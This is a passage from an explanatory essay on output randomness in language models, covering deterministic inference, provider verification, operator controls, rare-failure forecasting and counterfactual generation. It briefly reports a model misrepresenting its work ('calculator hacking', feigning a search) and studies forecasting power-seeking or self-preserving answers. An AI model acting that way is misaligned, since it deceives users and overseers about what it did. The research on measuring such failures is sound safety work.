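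Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. Decoding at that temperature is greedy and uses no random draw, so according to the proof, all 1,000 texts should have been the same. The lab got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were the same.

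That last result is the most convincing because the variation disappeared when the lab changed the kernels. But the test covered only one prompt and one model, and the number of distinct texts doesn't measure how much they differed in substance, as with the two birthplaces, which are both correct.

### What repeatability costs

The batch-invariant kernels were slower. In a test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, one GPU took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests of about 100 tokens each with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The lab's first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, or about 62 percent longer than normal. The lab had made little effort to optimize either version.

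LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how developers then built these kernels into SGLang, another open-source serving program. With the two faster of its three attention kernels, deterministic mode took 34 percent longer on average, with a range of 24 to 46 percent depending on the workload. LMSYS presents this as an improvement on the 62 percent in the earlier test, but its requests were at least ten times as long, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. In sets of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode never produced more than one. Users can also attach a seed to each request, which makes samples repeatable at temperatures above zero.

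At release, the deterministic mode did not support mixture-of-experts models or models split across more than two GPUs, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. These figures come from early versions, so the overhead may well have fallen since.

To reliably reproduce an answer after a complaint, an operator must already have had deterministic mode on when the answer was generated. If the original answer came from ordinary kernels, whose output can vary with server load, a deterministic rerun will give the same result every time, but that result may not be the original answer.

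Commercial services guarantee less than SGLang's deterministic mode provides. Hydari and Iqbal, citing OpenAI documentation from 2023, write that some services accept a seed or something like it but may describe the result as "best-effort" because their infrastructure can change. A seed secures only step 2 of the proof, not step 1. An identifier for the model version helps with another condition, since a customer can use it to detect a change in the weights since the disputed run. But two requests to the same version with the same seed can be put in different batches. An operator that needs a guarantee would have to run an open-weight model on its own machines or find a provider that offers batch-invariant serving.

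### How much the noise matters

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models on mathematics and coding problems, with both greedy decoding and random sampling. For the greedy tests, they ran each model in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In BF16, the 16-bit number format that most services use, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across configurations, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Accuracy varied by less than 2 points for the two models that don't write out long reasoning before they answer.

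The 9 points amount to only about three problems, because the competition has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the same reasoning model's accuracy varied by about 1 point, even though the text of more than 90 percent of its answers differed between configurations. Most of these differences probably did not affect whether the final answer was right, although gains and losses in accuracy could also have cancelled out.

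Outputs start to diverge where two tokens are almost equally probable. In one example from the study, one configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while another gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first configuration and "have" in the second, and all the text after that word could differ too.

Using 32-bit numbers (FP32) reduced the share of MATH500 answers that diverged to 2.2 percent, but doubled memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. LayerCast kept divergence below 3.4 percent and used 34 percent less memory than FP32. Batch-invariant kernels give exact repeats as long as the hardware and software stay the same, while higher precision makes a mismatch unlikely even on another type of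 GPU. This matters if an investigator examines a dispute after the operator has replaced its machines.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the noise in token probabilities. The researchers ran test questions 50 times, each time in a batch with other, randomly chosen questions, and tracked the ten most probable tokens at each step until the texts diverged. About 90 percent of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and roughly 1 percent varied by as much as 5 points. The variation was largest for tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, and similar for all four models and all four types of GPU.

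The softmax function explains this pattern. The noise in the scores is about equally large for all tokens, but its effect on a token's probability depends on what that probability already is. At a temperature of 1, a small change in a token's score changes its probability at the rate

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_i} = p_i(1 - p_i)$$

This is 0.25 for a token with a probability of 0.5, and 0.16 for one at 0.2 or 0.8, but only about 0.01 for one at 0.01 or 0.99.

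Suppose a different batch raises the support agent's score for looking up the order by 0.01. The probability of a look-up rises from 0.637 to about 0.639, and the recorded draw of 0.75 still leads to escalation. Had the draw been 0.638, the first run would have escalated the case and the replay would have looked up the order. A single step will therefore usually replay correctly even on a noisy server, but a long output contains many steps at which the draw could fall close to a boundary.

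### Is concurrency to blame?

Researchers agree that the order of addition matters, but not on why it changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute the change to thread scheduling, which determines the order in which parallel calculations run on the GPU. Fu and colleagues similarly attribute it to processes running concurrently on the GPU. Thinking Machines Lab calls this explanation a common mistake, because the order of addition almost never depends on which core finishes first in the calculations that turn a text into scores. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. The lab attributes the whole effect to the batch size and the way the server splits up requests.

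The evidence favours Thinking Machines Lab's explanation. Its batch-invariant kernels produced the same text every time while still running in parallel on many cores, and SGLang's tests gave the same result with several attention kernels. Yuan and colleagues did not test scheduling separately from the hardware and batch sizes they varied, either of which can change the order of addition on its own. Fu and colleagues found variation even with a fixed number of requests in the batch, which seems harder to explain. But the other questions in the batch changed from run to run and would have differed in length, which could also change how kernels divide the work.

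The two studies also found opposite effects of batch size. Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware and found more variation with smaller batches, while Fu and colleagues varied the other questions in the batch and found more variation with larger ones. Both findings could be correct because the studies compared different things, but neither is a good basis for choosing a batch size.

The dispute matters for responsibility because a provider could treat the noise as unavoidable if it came from unpredictable timing inside the chip. If it comes from kernels that lack batch invariance, it results from a choice of speed over repeatability, and whoever runs the server can reverse that choice by accepting a known slowdown.

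### Checking an output from outside

A customer or auditor may also doubt that the provider ran the model it advertised. A provider can save money by quantizing the model (storing its weights with fewer bits), or it can add an undisclosed instruction to the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues report that Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, evaluated companies serving the model and found that some reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity to a reference version on a coarse measure of tool calling. An outsider can't detect such changes by rerunning a request and comparing the texts, because reruns of the advertised model differ too. Two recent methods test whether the differences are larger than numerical noise would produce, but both require a trusted copy of the model.

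Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, uses the seed. Many serving programs sample by adding a random number, fixed by the seed and scaled by the temperature, to every token's score, and then taking the token with the highest total. This gives each token the same chance as a draw on the line from 0 to 1. The verifier runs the provider's complete text through the trusted copy in a single pass, adds the same random numbers, and sees which token it would have chosen at each position. If the provider's token is *c* and the verifier's choice is *v*, the discrepancy is

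$$\delta = (z_v + T g_v) - (z_c + T g_c)$$

where *z* is a score, *g* the random number added to it, and *T* the temperature. The discrepancy is zero when the tokens match, small when they were nearly tied, and large when noise is an unlikely explanation. The verifier averages it over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs known to be honest.

Feeding in the provider's own text prevents one mismatch from affecting the rest of the comparison. Over 98 percent of tokens matched in honest runs, but if each token matched independently with probability 0.98, only 13 percent of 100-token texts would match completely.

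Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models and generated about a million tokens in each configuration. They report accuracy as AUC, where 1 means a test separates honest from altered runs perfectly and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. Token-DiFR detected quantization to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. It needed about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect subtler compression of the stored calculations that a model reuses for earlier tokens. The method had more trouble with a mixture-of-experts model when the honest runs came from different types of GPU. In that case, the standard version could not reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, though it could when the provider and verifier used the same hardware.

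Without a shared seed, a verifier can measure how improbable the provider's tokens are on average. Detecting quantization this way takes roughly five to ten times as many samples as with a shared seed, and a provider can defeat the test by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right. For open-weight models, a customer can instead send test requests at a temperature of zero, where no seed is needed.

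*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) compares the model's internal calculations instead of its tokens. For every 32 tokens, the provider saves a 258-byte fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, since rounding disturbs large values least. The verifier recomputes these values and counts how many differ substantially. In honest runs on various hardware, at most 28 of the 128 values differed, compared with at least 67 when the prompt was altered and at least 125 when the model was different. A threshold of 38 therefore separated the groups with no false positives or false negatives. But Ong and colleagues chose their thresholds after looking at the errors in these experiments, so this result doesn't estimate the error rate on new models or hardware. They also acknowledge that small changes to a prompt are much harder to detect, and that 8-bit and 16-bit calculations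 differ by only a small margin.

TOPLOC also doesn't check the sampling. A provider could generate the answer with a cheap model and use the advertised model only to compute the fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues add that the provider could even write arbitrary text and fingerprint it afterwards. Token-DiFR would catch this, because the tokens have to be consistent with the seed. Presumably, the provider must also be unable to choose the seed after seeing the output, since it could otherwise try many seeds and keep the answer it liked best.

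These methods are better at checking a service than at settling a dispute about one answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that slightly misconfigured models often produced over 95 percent of the same tokens as the correct one, so a ten-token instruction to escalate a case provides little evidence of whether the model was configured correctly. The developer of a proprietary model usually holds the only trusted copy, so an outsider can't run either test without the developer's help.

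### What a replay can settle

Hydari and Iqbal recommend seeded runs for diagnosis, both in testing and after an incident. If the company recorded enough of the support agent's run, an engineer can feed the agent the same tool results and change one thing at a time, such as the refund policy or the program that parses the output. If the agent still escalates after the engineer replaces an outdated policy with the current one, the outdated policy was not necessary for this escalation. The engineer has to reuse the recorded tool results because the order may have shipped since the original run, and a new lookup would then change a second input.

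The engineer can vary the temperature in the same way. A temperature of 0.5 would have turned this escalation into a look-up, but that doesn't show the lower setting is better for every customer. A draw of 0.90 leads to a clarifying question at a temperature of 1 and to an escalation at 0.5. To compare the settings, the engineer needs the probability of each action, which a single draw doesn't reveal.

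A successful replay also doesn't show that anyone should have foreseen this particular escalation. Nobody had the customer's message before Friday evening, so nobody could have run it. Repeatability allows prediction only for requests that someone has already run under the same conditions, and another customer with the same complaint will probably word it differently, which changes the scores. The company could have foreseen the rate of escalations from ordinary test runs, even if nobody could replay them.

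## Experiments on what developers and operators can control

A replay can show why the support agent escalated the refund case on Friday, but someone has to change the system to prevent the next bad escalation. Some changes alter the output distribution so that a bad output is less likely on every run, while others stop an individual bad output before it does harm.

| Lever | Who usually holds it | What it does |
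|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Reshapes the distribution for every operator at once |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | Operator | Reshapes the distribution |
| Sampler settings | Operator, if the service accepts them | Reshapes the distribution |
| Constrained decoding | Operator, if the server supports it | Removes chosen outputs from the distribution |
| Selection among several samples | Operator | Discards draws, which favours common outputs |
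| Output filter | Developer, operator or both | Blocks single draws |
| Limits on tools | Operator | Blocks actions, whatever the text |
| Human approval | Operator | Blocks single draws |

### Changing the odds

Training can change output probabilities a lot, including in ways the developer probably never intended. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models for a random digit and recorded the probabilities of the first token. The base version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, had been trained only to continue text, and it gave every digit a probability between 6 and 14 percent. The version with further training in reasoning gave the digit 3 a probability of 69 percent.

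The wording of the context also matters, and its effect is hard to predict. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even innocent rewording of a harmful request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They varied the user's request, but the system prompt is part of the same context, so an operator who edits one sentence of the system prompt should probably test again.

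Sampler settings are more predictable and less powerful. The softmax formula implies that the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \exp\left(\frac{z_i - z_j}{T}\right)$$

which stays above 1 at every temperature if token *i* has the higher score. An operator can therefore make escalation rarer or more common, but no temperature will make it more likely than the look-up. Gu and colleagues tried to correct the bias in random numbers from Qwen3 models with temperatures from 0 to 10 and many values of top-p and top-k. None of the settings worked, and at very high temperatures the models often failed to give an answer in the required format.

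It is also unclear how much control operators of current frontier models still have over the sampler. OpenAI's reasoning models don't support temperature or top-p, as the exam experiment showed. *UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) reports a temperature of 1 for GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv et al., 2026) reports the same for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But 1 is the usual default, so the results could be the same even if a service accepted the setting and ignored it. An operator can check by sending the same request a hundred times at a low temperature and a hundred times at a high one, and comparing the spread of answers.

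### Forbidding tokens

Unlike the other settings, constrained decoding guarantees that invalid tokens are never selected. The operator specifies which outputs are valid, such as a list of permitted actions or a data format. Before each draw, the program masks every token that couldn't continue a valid output by setting its score to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is 0, a masked token has no chance of selection, and the softmax function divides the probability among the rest. If the operator masks denial in the support example at *T* = 1, the probability of the look-up rises from 0.637 to 0.649 (12.182 / 18.757), and that of escalation rises from 0.202 to 0.206. If the operator masks everything except the look-up until the agent has looked up the order, the first action is the same on every run.

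The guarantee covers only the form of an output, so a valid refund instruction can still name the wrong amount. Masking can also distort the distribution, because it works one token at a time. Suppose the permitted outputs are "refund order" and "check order". The model starts with "refund" with probability 0.9, then continues with "denied" 99 times in 100 and "order" otherwise. It starts with "check" with probability 0.1, always followed by "order". Without a mask, the agent would write "refund order" in 0.9 percent of runs. With a mask, the sampler still draws "refund" first in 90 percent of runs, but "denied" is then blocked, so the agent issues a refund in all of them. If the program instead discarded invalid outputs and tried again, the share would be 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1), or about 8 percent. An operator who adds a mask to make an agent safer should measure again how often the agent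 takes each action.

### Stopping a draw

An operator can also run the same request several times and act only on an answer that recurs. If the support agent runs five times and the program requires three matching actions, the chance of a denial falls from one in 53 to about one in 15,000. The program chooses the look-up in 74 percent of cases, up from 64, and can send cases without three matching actions to a person. But voting favors the most likely action, so it makes things worse if that action is wrong.

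An output filter checks each finished answer and either releases or blocks it. Its weakness is that it also blocks some good answers. A filter that catches 99 percent of bad answers and wrongly stops 1 percent of good ones works tolerably against denials, where it would block about ten good answers for every 19 bad ones. Against a failure that occurs once in a million answers, it would block 10,000 good answers for each bad one. Filters are also harder to build for the outputs that matter most. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that operators could easily filter a specific bad token, but the behaviour people worry about usually extends over long passages or many actions.

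Limits on tools avoid this recognition problem. If the refund tool blocks payments above $50, a request for $5,000 fails regardless of how the agent came to make it. But the limit doesn't affect what the agent writes to the customer, and a promise of $5,000 may cause trouble even if no payment follows.

Human approval can catch errors of any kind, but checking ten million answers at 30 seconds each would take about 83,000 hours, or more than a year of full-time work for 40 people. Most operators will therefore reserve human approval for a few consequential actions. The reviewer also sees only one sampled output, and can't tell from it how often the agent would have done something else.

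### Rare outputs at scale

Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million per request, and the system handles ten million requests. The expected number of such outputs is 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10, and the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^7} \approx 1 - e^{-10} \approx 0.99995$$

With one million requests, the expected number is one, but the chance of seeing any is only 63 percent. (Angell and colleagues approximate that chance by the expected number in a footnote, which is accurate only when the expected number is small.)

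Tests before release have the same problem in reverse. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent test runs all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean test, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 0.05:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A test of 10,000 runs without a failure therefore rules out failure rates above about one in 3,300. At that rate, ten million requests would still produce about 3,000 failures. To rule out a rate of one in a million, an operator needs three million runs without a failure. Even then, the result holds only if the test requests resemble real ones and the checker catches every failure.

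Operators usually test on a much smaller scale. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests customer-service agents in batches of 100 simulated runs, each of which takes less than ten minutes. The tests caught failed tool calls and a server that was missing the program that parses them. These faults are frequent enough to show up in 100 runs, but a batch of that size can only rule out failure rates above 3 percent. Nubank also replaces any tool that changes something with a stand-in that returns an artificial response, so the tests don't show what happens after a call reaches the real system.

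### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Direct tests can't find the rarest failures, so several groups have tried to extrapolate. A test query that produced a safe answer still had some probability of producing a harmful one, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call its elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Researchers can estimate this probability by sampling many answers, or calculate it directly if the harmful output is one fixed sentence. The riskiest queries matter most, and the method predicts the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of queries.

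To do this, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score decreases roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and on a straight line it shrinks by a quarter again with every further tenfold increase in queries. One query in 10,000 should therefore reach 10^−2.25, or about 0.6 percent, and one in 100,000 should reach about 2 percent. A developer who tested 1,000 queries could expect the worst of 100,000 to produce the harmful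 output about once in 50 attempts.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 or so on average.

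The researchers also tested the effect of system prompts, using 100,000 that Claude wrote for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They measured how likely each prompt made the model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 on questions where no tested prompt had made the bad answer more likely than not. This is relevant to a developer whose model will run under thousands of operators' prompts, although multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what an agent would do.

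The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and that the test includes the riskiest kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that it can fail badly otherwise. On real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They propose training the model so that its worst failures lie closer to the line used for the forecast. In a game where the model must not reveal a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler form of the training gave a median improvement of a factor of 3.3. At least in small experiments, then, a developer can make a model's failures more foreseeable.

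In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had an unreleased model write a new one. They measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers and compared them with the rates after release. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This figure overstates the method's accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall. But the simulation had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half.

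Its worst forecast was 21 times too low. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix. They also concede that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. (The chance is about 10 percent.)

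### Estimating rare outputs directly

Researchers can also make a rare output more common and then correct for the change, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose an agent denies refunds once in 10,000 runs. An engineer alters the model so that it denies one in ten, and runs it 500 times. About 50 runs end in denial, but each was 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original, so each gets a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, which is the original rate of one in 10,000. In practice the weight differs for each output, and the method works poorly if the altered model fails in different ways from the original.

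Angell and colleagues made the model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with ordinary repeated sampling.

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, studied even rarer outputs, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used tiny language models with one to four layers, for which they could find the true probabilities by brute force in about 4.3 billion runs. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs. Two methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that lead to the rare token. The other two fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or scores and extrapolated from it. Both importance sampling methods did better than both extrapolation methods, and the simpler extrapolation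 method was barely better than guessing a constant.

All the models in this experiment decoded greedily, so the randomness came entirely from the inputs. An operator who sets the temperature to zero still has to worry about rare outputs, because a rare message may make a bad token the most likely one.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in this work. First, for the rarest tokens, the search often finds no suitable input and returns an estimate of zero. Second, Wu and Hilton corrected these zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu instead split the rare event into a series of likelier steps. For example, five steps that each have a one in ten chance give a combined chance of one in 100,000. When overestimates and underestimates count about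 equally, their method was more accurate than the better of the two extrapolations on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates count much more, the older method can score better because it tends to overestimate. Whoever uses such an estimate to approve a release therefore has to decide which error is worse, and can be asked to justify that choice.

### Should operators switch sampling off?

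Greedy decoding on batch-invariant kernels gives each request one answer. This is useful to an operator because a request that passed a test will get the same answer in service, and no customer can be harmed because random sampling happened to produce a bad answer.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue against making deterministic output the norm. They say that a language model is a distribution over answers, and that looking at only one answer per prompt hides both its abilities and its dangers. They prefer stable distributions and meanings to identical text, but accept deterministic modes for debugging.

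In their main experiment on this point, Joshi and colleagues gave 17 models questions from four older language tests, in both the original wording and reworded versions. They compared one greedy answer with a majority vote over ten samples at a temperature of 0.7. For each method, they divided accuracy on the reworded questions by accuracy on the originals. For Claude, this ratio was 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding and 0.85 to 0.91 with voting. The ratio was also higher with voting for nearly all the other models.

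The experiment changes both the randomness and the number of answers. A vote over ten answers should beat a single answer, so the comparison doesn't show that one sampled answer is better for a user than one greedy answer. Many of the models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are also old. Most importantly, batch-invariant kernels don't require greedy decoding. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts seeds, so an operator could draw ten samples with ten recorded seeds, take the vote, and reproduce every sample later.

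Angell and colleagues provide better evidence that testing one answer per prompt hides risk. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. Llama also ranked as safer than Qwen 2.5 7B until they sampled about 1,000 answers per request.

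An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63 percent of requests at least once. But the same judge flagged only 18 percent of requests for Olmo 3 7B, which implies at most about one false alarm in 50,000 answers for that model. Unless the judge was much less accurate on Llama's answers, most of the 74 percent of requests it flagged for Llama probably did produce a harmful answer.

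These results show that greedy tests poorly predict how a service that samples will behave. They don't show that a greedy service is more dangerous. If a greedy service refuses a harmful request, a user who repeats it 10,000 times will only get the same refusal. But rewording the request may still work, and Joshi and colleagues note that an attack that succeeds once against a deterministic system will succeed every time. An operator should at least test with the settings it will use in service.

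### Asking a model to be random

Some operators want an agent to choose at random, such as when a company instructs its support agent to send a random one in ten refunds to a person for checking. The agent may not select refunds at that rate, even though the sampler draws at random.

Gu and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, gave Gemini models a similar task. An agent had to pick one of four servers to inspect. It was instructed to choose each with equal probability, because an attacker who knew its habits would attack the server it inspected least. Equal probabilities limit the attacker's success rate to 75 percent, the lowest the agent can achieve. The models could state this strategy, but over 1,024 independent runs they neglected some servers so much that the attack would have succeeded 96.6 to 99.9 percent of the time.

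UnpredictaBench (Abaskohi and colleagues) covers 448 tasks that call for random answers, from drawing a number from a named distribution to shuffling a list. Each model answers each task 100 times, and a statistical test compares its answers with 10,000 correct draws. No model passed more than 40 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 15 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5 percent, both less than Qwen 3.5 2B, a far smaller model. The test is lenient, since a model fails a task only if a correct sampler would match that poorly less than once in 10,000 times. But the main runs had reasoning switched off, and many tasks require the model to work out a distribution from a program or a story, so some failures may come more from getting the distribution wrong than from sampling it badly.

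Guo and colleagues tried to make the models themselves produce better randomness. Random strings from six models were all biased. Kimi K2.5, for instance, used only 29 of 95 available characters. The researchers therefore had the model write two strings and compare them character by character. If both strings have the same bias, either character in a pair is equally likely to be the larger, so the comparison gives a nearly fair coin toss unless ties are common. This method came closest to the target distribution in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution.

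For an operator, an external random number generator is better than letting the agent choose, although Guo and colleagues consider the generator a way of hiding a missing skill. One line of ordinary code can select one refund in ten exactly as intended, and the program can record the number it drew. An operator who leaves the selection to the agent can't honestly claim that customers had equal chances. Gu and colleagues found that strong models can turn a supplied random number into a draw from a specified distribution.

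### Who could have prevented what

Test runs would have shown the operator how often its agent escalates cases. But a test like Nubank's would have replaced the escalation tool with a stand-in that reported success, so it would not have revealed that nobody was staffing the queue on Saturdays. The operator could have discovered this only by following a case after the agent had finished with it. It could then have staffed the queue or required a look-up before escalation. The developer could have trained the model to give escalation a lower score, but it had no way of knowing that escalation was harmful at this company.

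Developers are better placed than operators to find rare outputs, so they bear more of the responsibility for them. A small operator will probably never see a one-in-a-million output, but a developer whose model answers a billion requests can expect a thousand. The developer also has the traffic needed to run a simulation like OpenAI's. Outsiders can run a similar simulation on public conversations, but when Williams and colleagues did so, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. If a developer knows of a rare failure and doesn't tell operators, the operators can hardly be expected to find it themselves.

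Operators can prevent some harms they have never observed. A cap on refunds stops a $5,000 payment whether it would have come up once in a hundred runs or once in a billion. Users can prevent much less, except by checking an answer before acting on it. But a user who sends the same harmful request thousands of times until the model complies has control over the odds of getting a harmful answer, because he chooses the number of attempts.

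Free text is the hardest output for anyone to control. No one can list in a mask every false statement an agent might write, and limiting the agent's tools doesn't stop a customer from believing what she reads. Training, filters and human review can make false statements rarer, but none of them can guarantee that the next answer is true.

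## Experiments that ask what the model would have said otherwise

After the missed rent payment, the customer may ask whether the support agent would have looked up her order if she had mentioned that she needed the money by Saturday. To get an answer about her case, the company can add that sentence to her message, keep the random number the sampler used on Friday evening, and see which action the sampler selects. Or it can run the changed message many times with new random numbers and count the look-ups, as in the test for the tracking condition, which gives a rate for messages like hers.

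Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, describe this difference in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's terms. Changing a system and running it again with fresh noise is an intervention. A counterfactual is what would have happened on a past occasion had the system been different. They complain that language model researchers often use the two words loosely, and many experiments described as studying counterfactuals do use fresh noise.

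### Separating the noise from the model

To reuse the noise, an engineer must know exactly how the sampler turns it into a token. The sampler described so far uses one number between 0 and 1 for each token. Most research on counterfactuals uses the Gumbel-max method instead, the one that Token-DiFR relies on. It adds a separate random number $g_i$ to the logarithm of each token's probability and takes the largest total:

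$$\text{selected token} = \arg\max_i \,(\log p_i + g_i)$$

The numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library for AI models, works this way.

All the randomness is now in the $g_i$, and the model determines the rest. An engineer can therefore change the prompt, let the model compute new probabilities, and add the original noise to obtain the counterfactual token. The engineer then appends that token and repeats the process at the next position, using the original noise for that position.

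Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, store the state of the random number generator before each token and regenerate the sampling noise when they need it. Each state takes 16 numbers in PyTorch, whereas storing the noise directly would take one number per vocabulary entry for every token of output. The original seed alone isn't enough to change a word in the middle of an answer and continue from there, because the generator would start again from its first number while the text resumed at, say, its twentieth token.

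If nobody stored anything, an engineer can still infer noise that fits the text. Ravfogel and colleagues call their procedure hindsight Gumbel sampling. At each position it works as follows:

1. Draw a total from the Gumbel distribution for the token that actually appears in the text.
2. Draw a total for every other token, subject to the condition that it is lower.
3. Subtract each token's log-probability from its total, which leaves the noise.

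With the original model and prompt, this noise reproduces the original text. But many other sets of noise would also reproduce it, so the engineer has to repeat the procedure and gets a probability that the output would have changed. This is like knowing, with the simpler sampler, that the agent escalated the case, and therefore that the number was between 0.637 and 0.839, but not that it was 0.75.

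### Same probabilities, different verdicts

The choice of sampler makes no difference to how often each token appears, but it does affect counterfactuals. Suppose a model can produce three tokens, and a change to the prompt shifts their probabilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Changed prompt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

With the original prompt, the sampler drew B. Would it have drawn B with the changed prompt?

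B's log-probability is the same with both prompts, so under Gumbel-max it wins both times with the same noise only if it beats A and C at their higher probabilities, which are 0.4 for A (after the change) and 0.4 for C (before it). The chance of that is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4), or 1/3. B wins with the original prompt with probability 0.4, and when it does, the chance that it would also have won with the changed one is (1/3) / 0.4 = 5/6. In the remaining sixth of cases, the sampler would have drawn A.

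With the unit-interval sampler and the tokens in the order A, B, C, the number that selected B lay between 0.2 and 0.6. After the change, A covers 0 to 0.4 and B covers 0.4 to 0.8. Half of the numbers that originally selected B now select A, so the sampler selects B again with probability 1/2.

Even the order of the tokens on the line matters. If B comes first, it covers 0 to 0.4 with either prompt, so an output of B stays B when the prompt changes. An output of B also stays B if B comes last.

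More test runs would not settle which of these answers is right. B appears in 40 of 100 runs with either prompt, but the two sets of 40 could be identical or have no run in common. The rates are therefore compatible with any answer from "B would certainly have stayed" to "B would certainly have changed". Ravfogel and colleagues point out more generally that two causal models can give the same result for every intervention but different counterfactuals.

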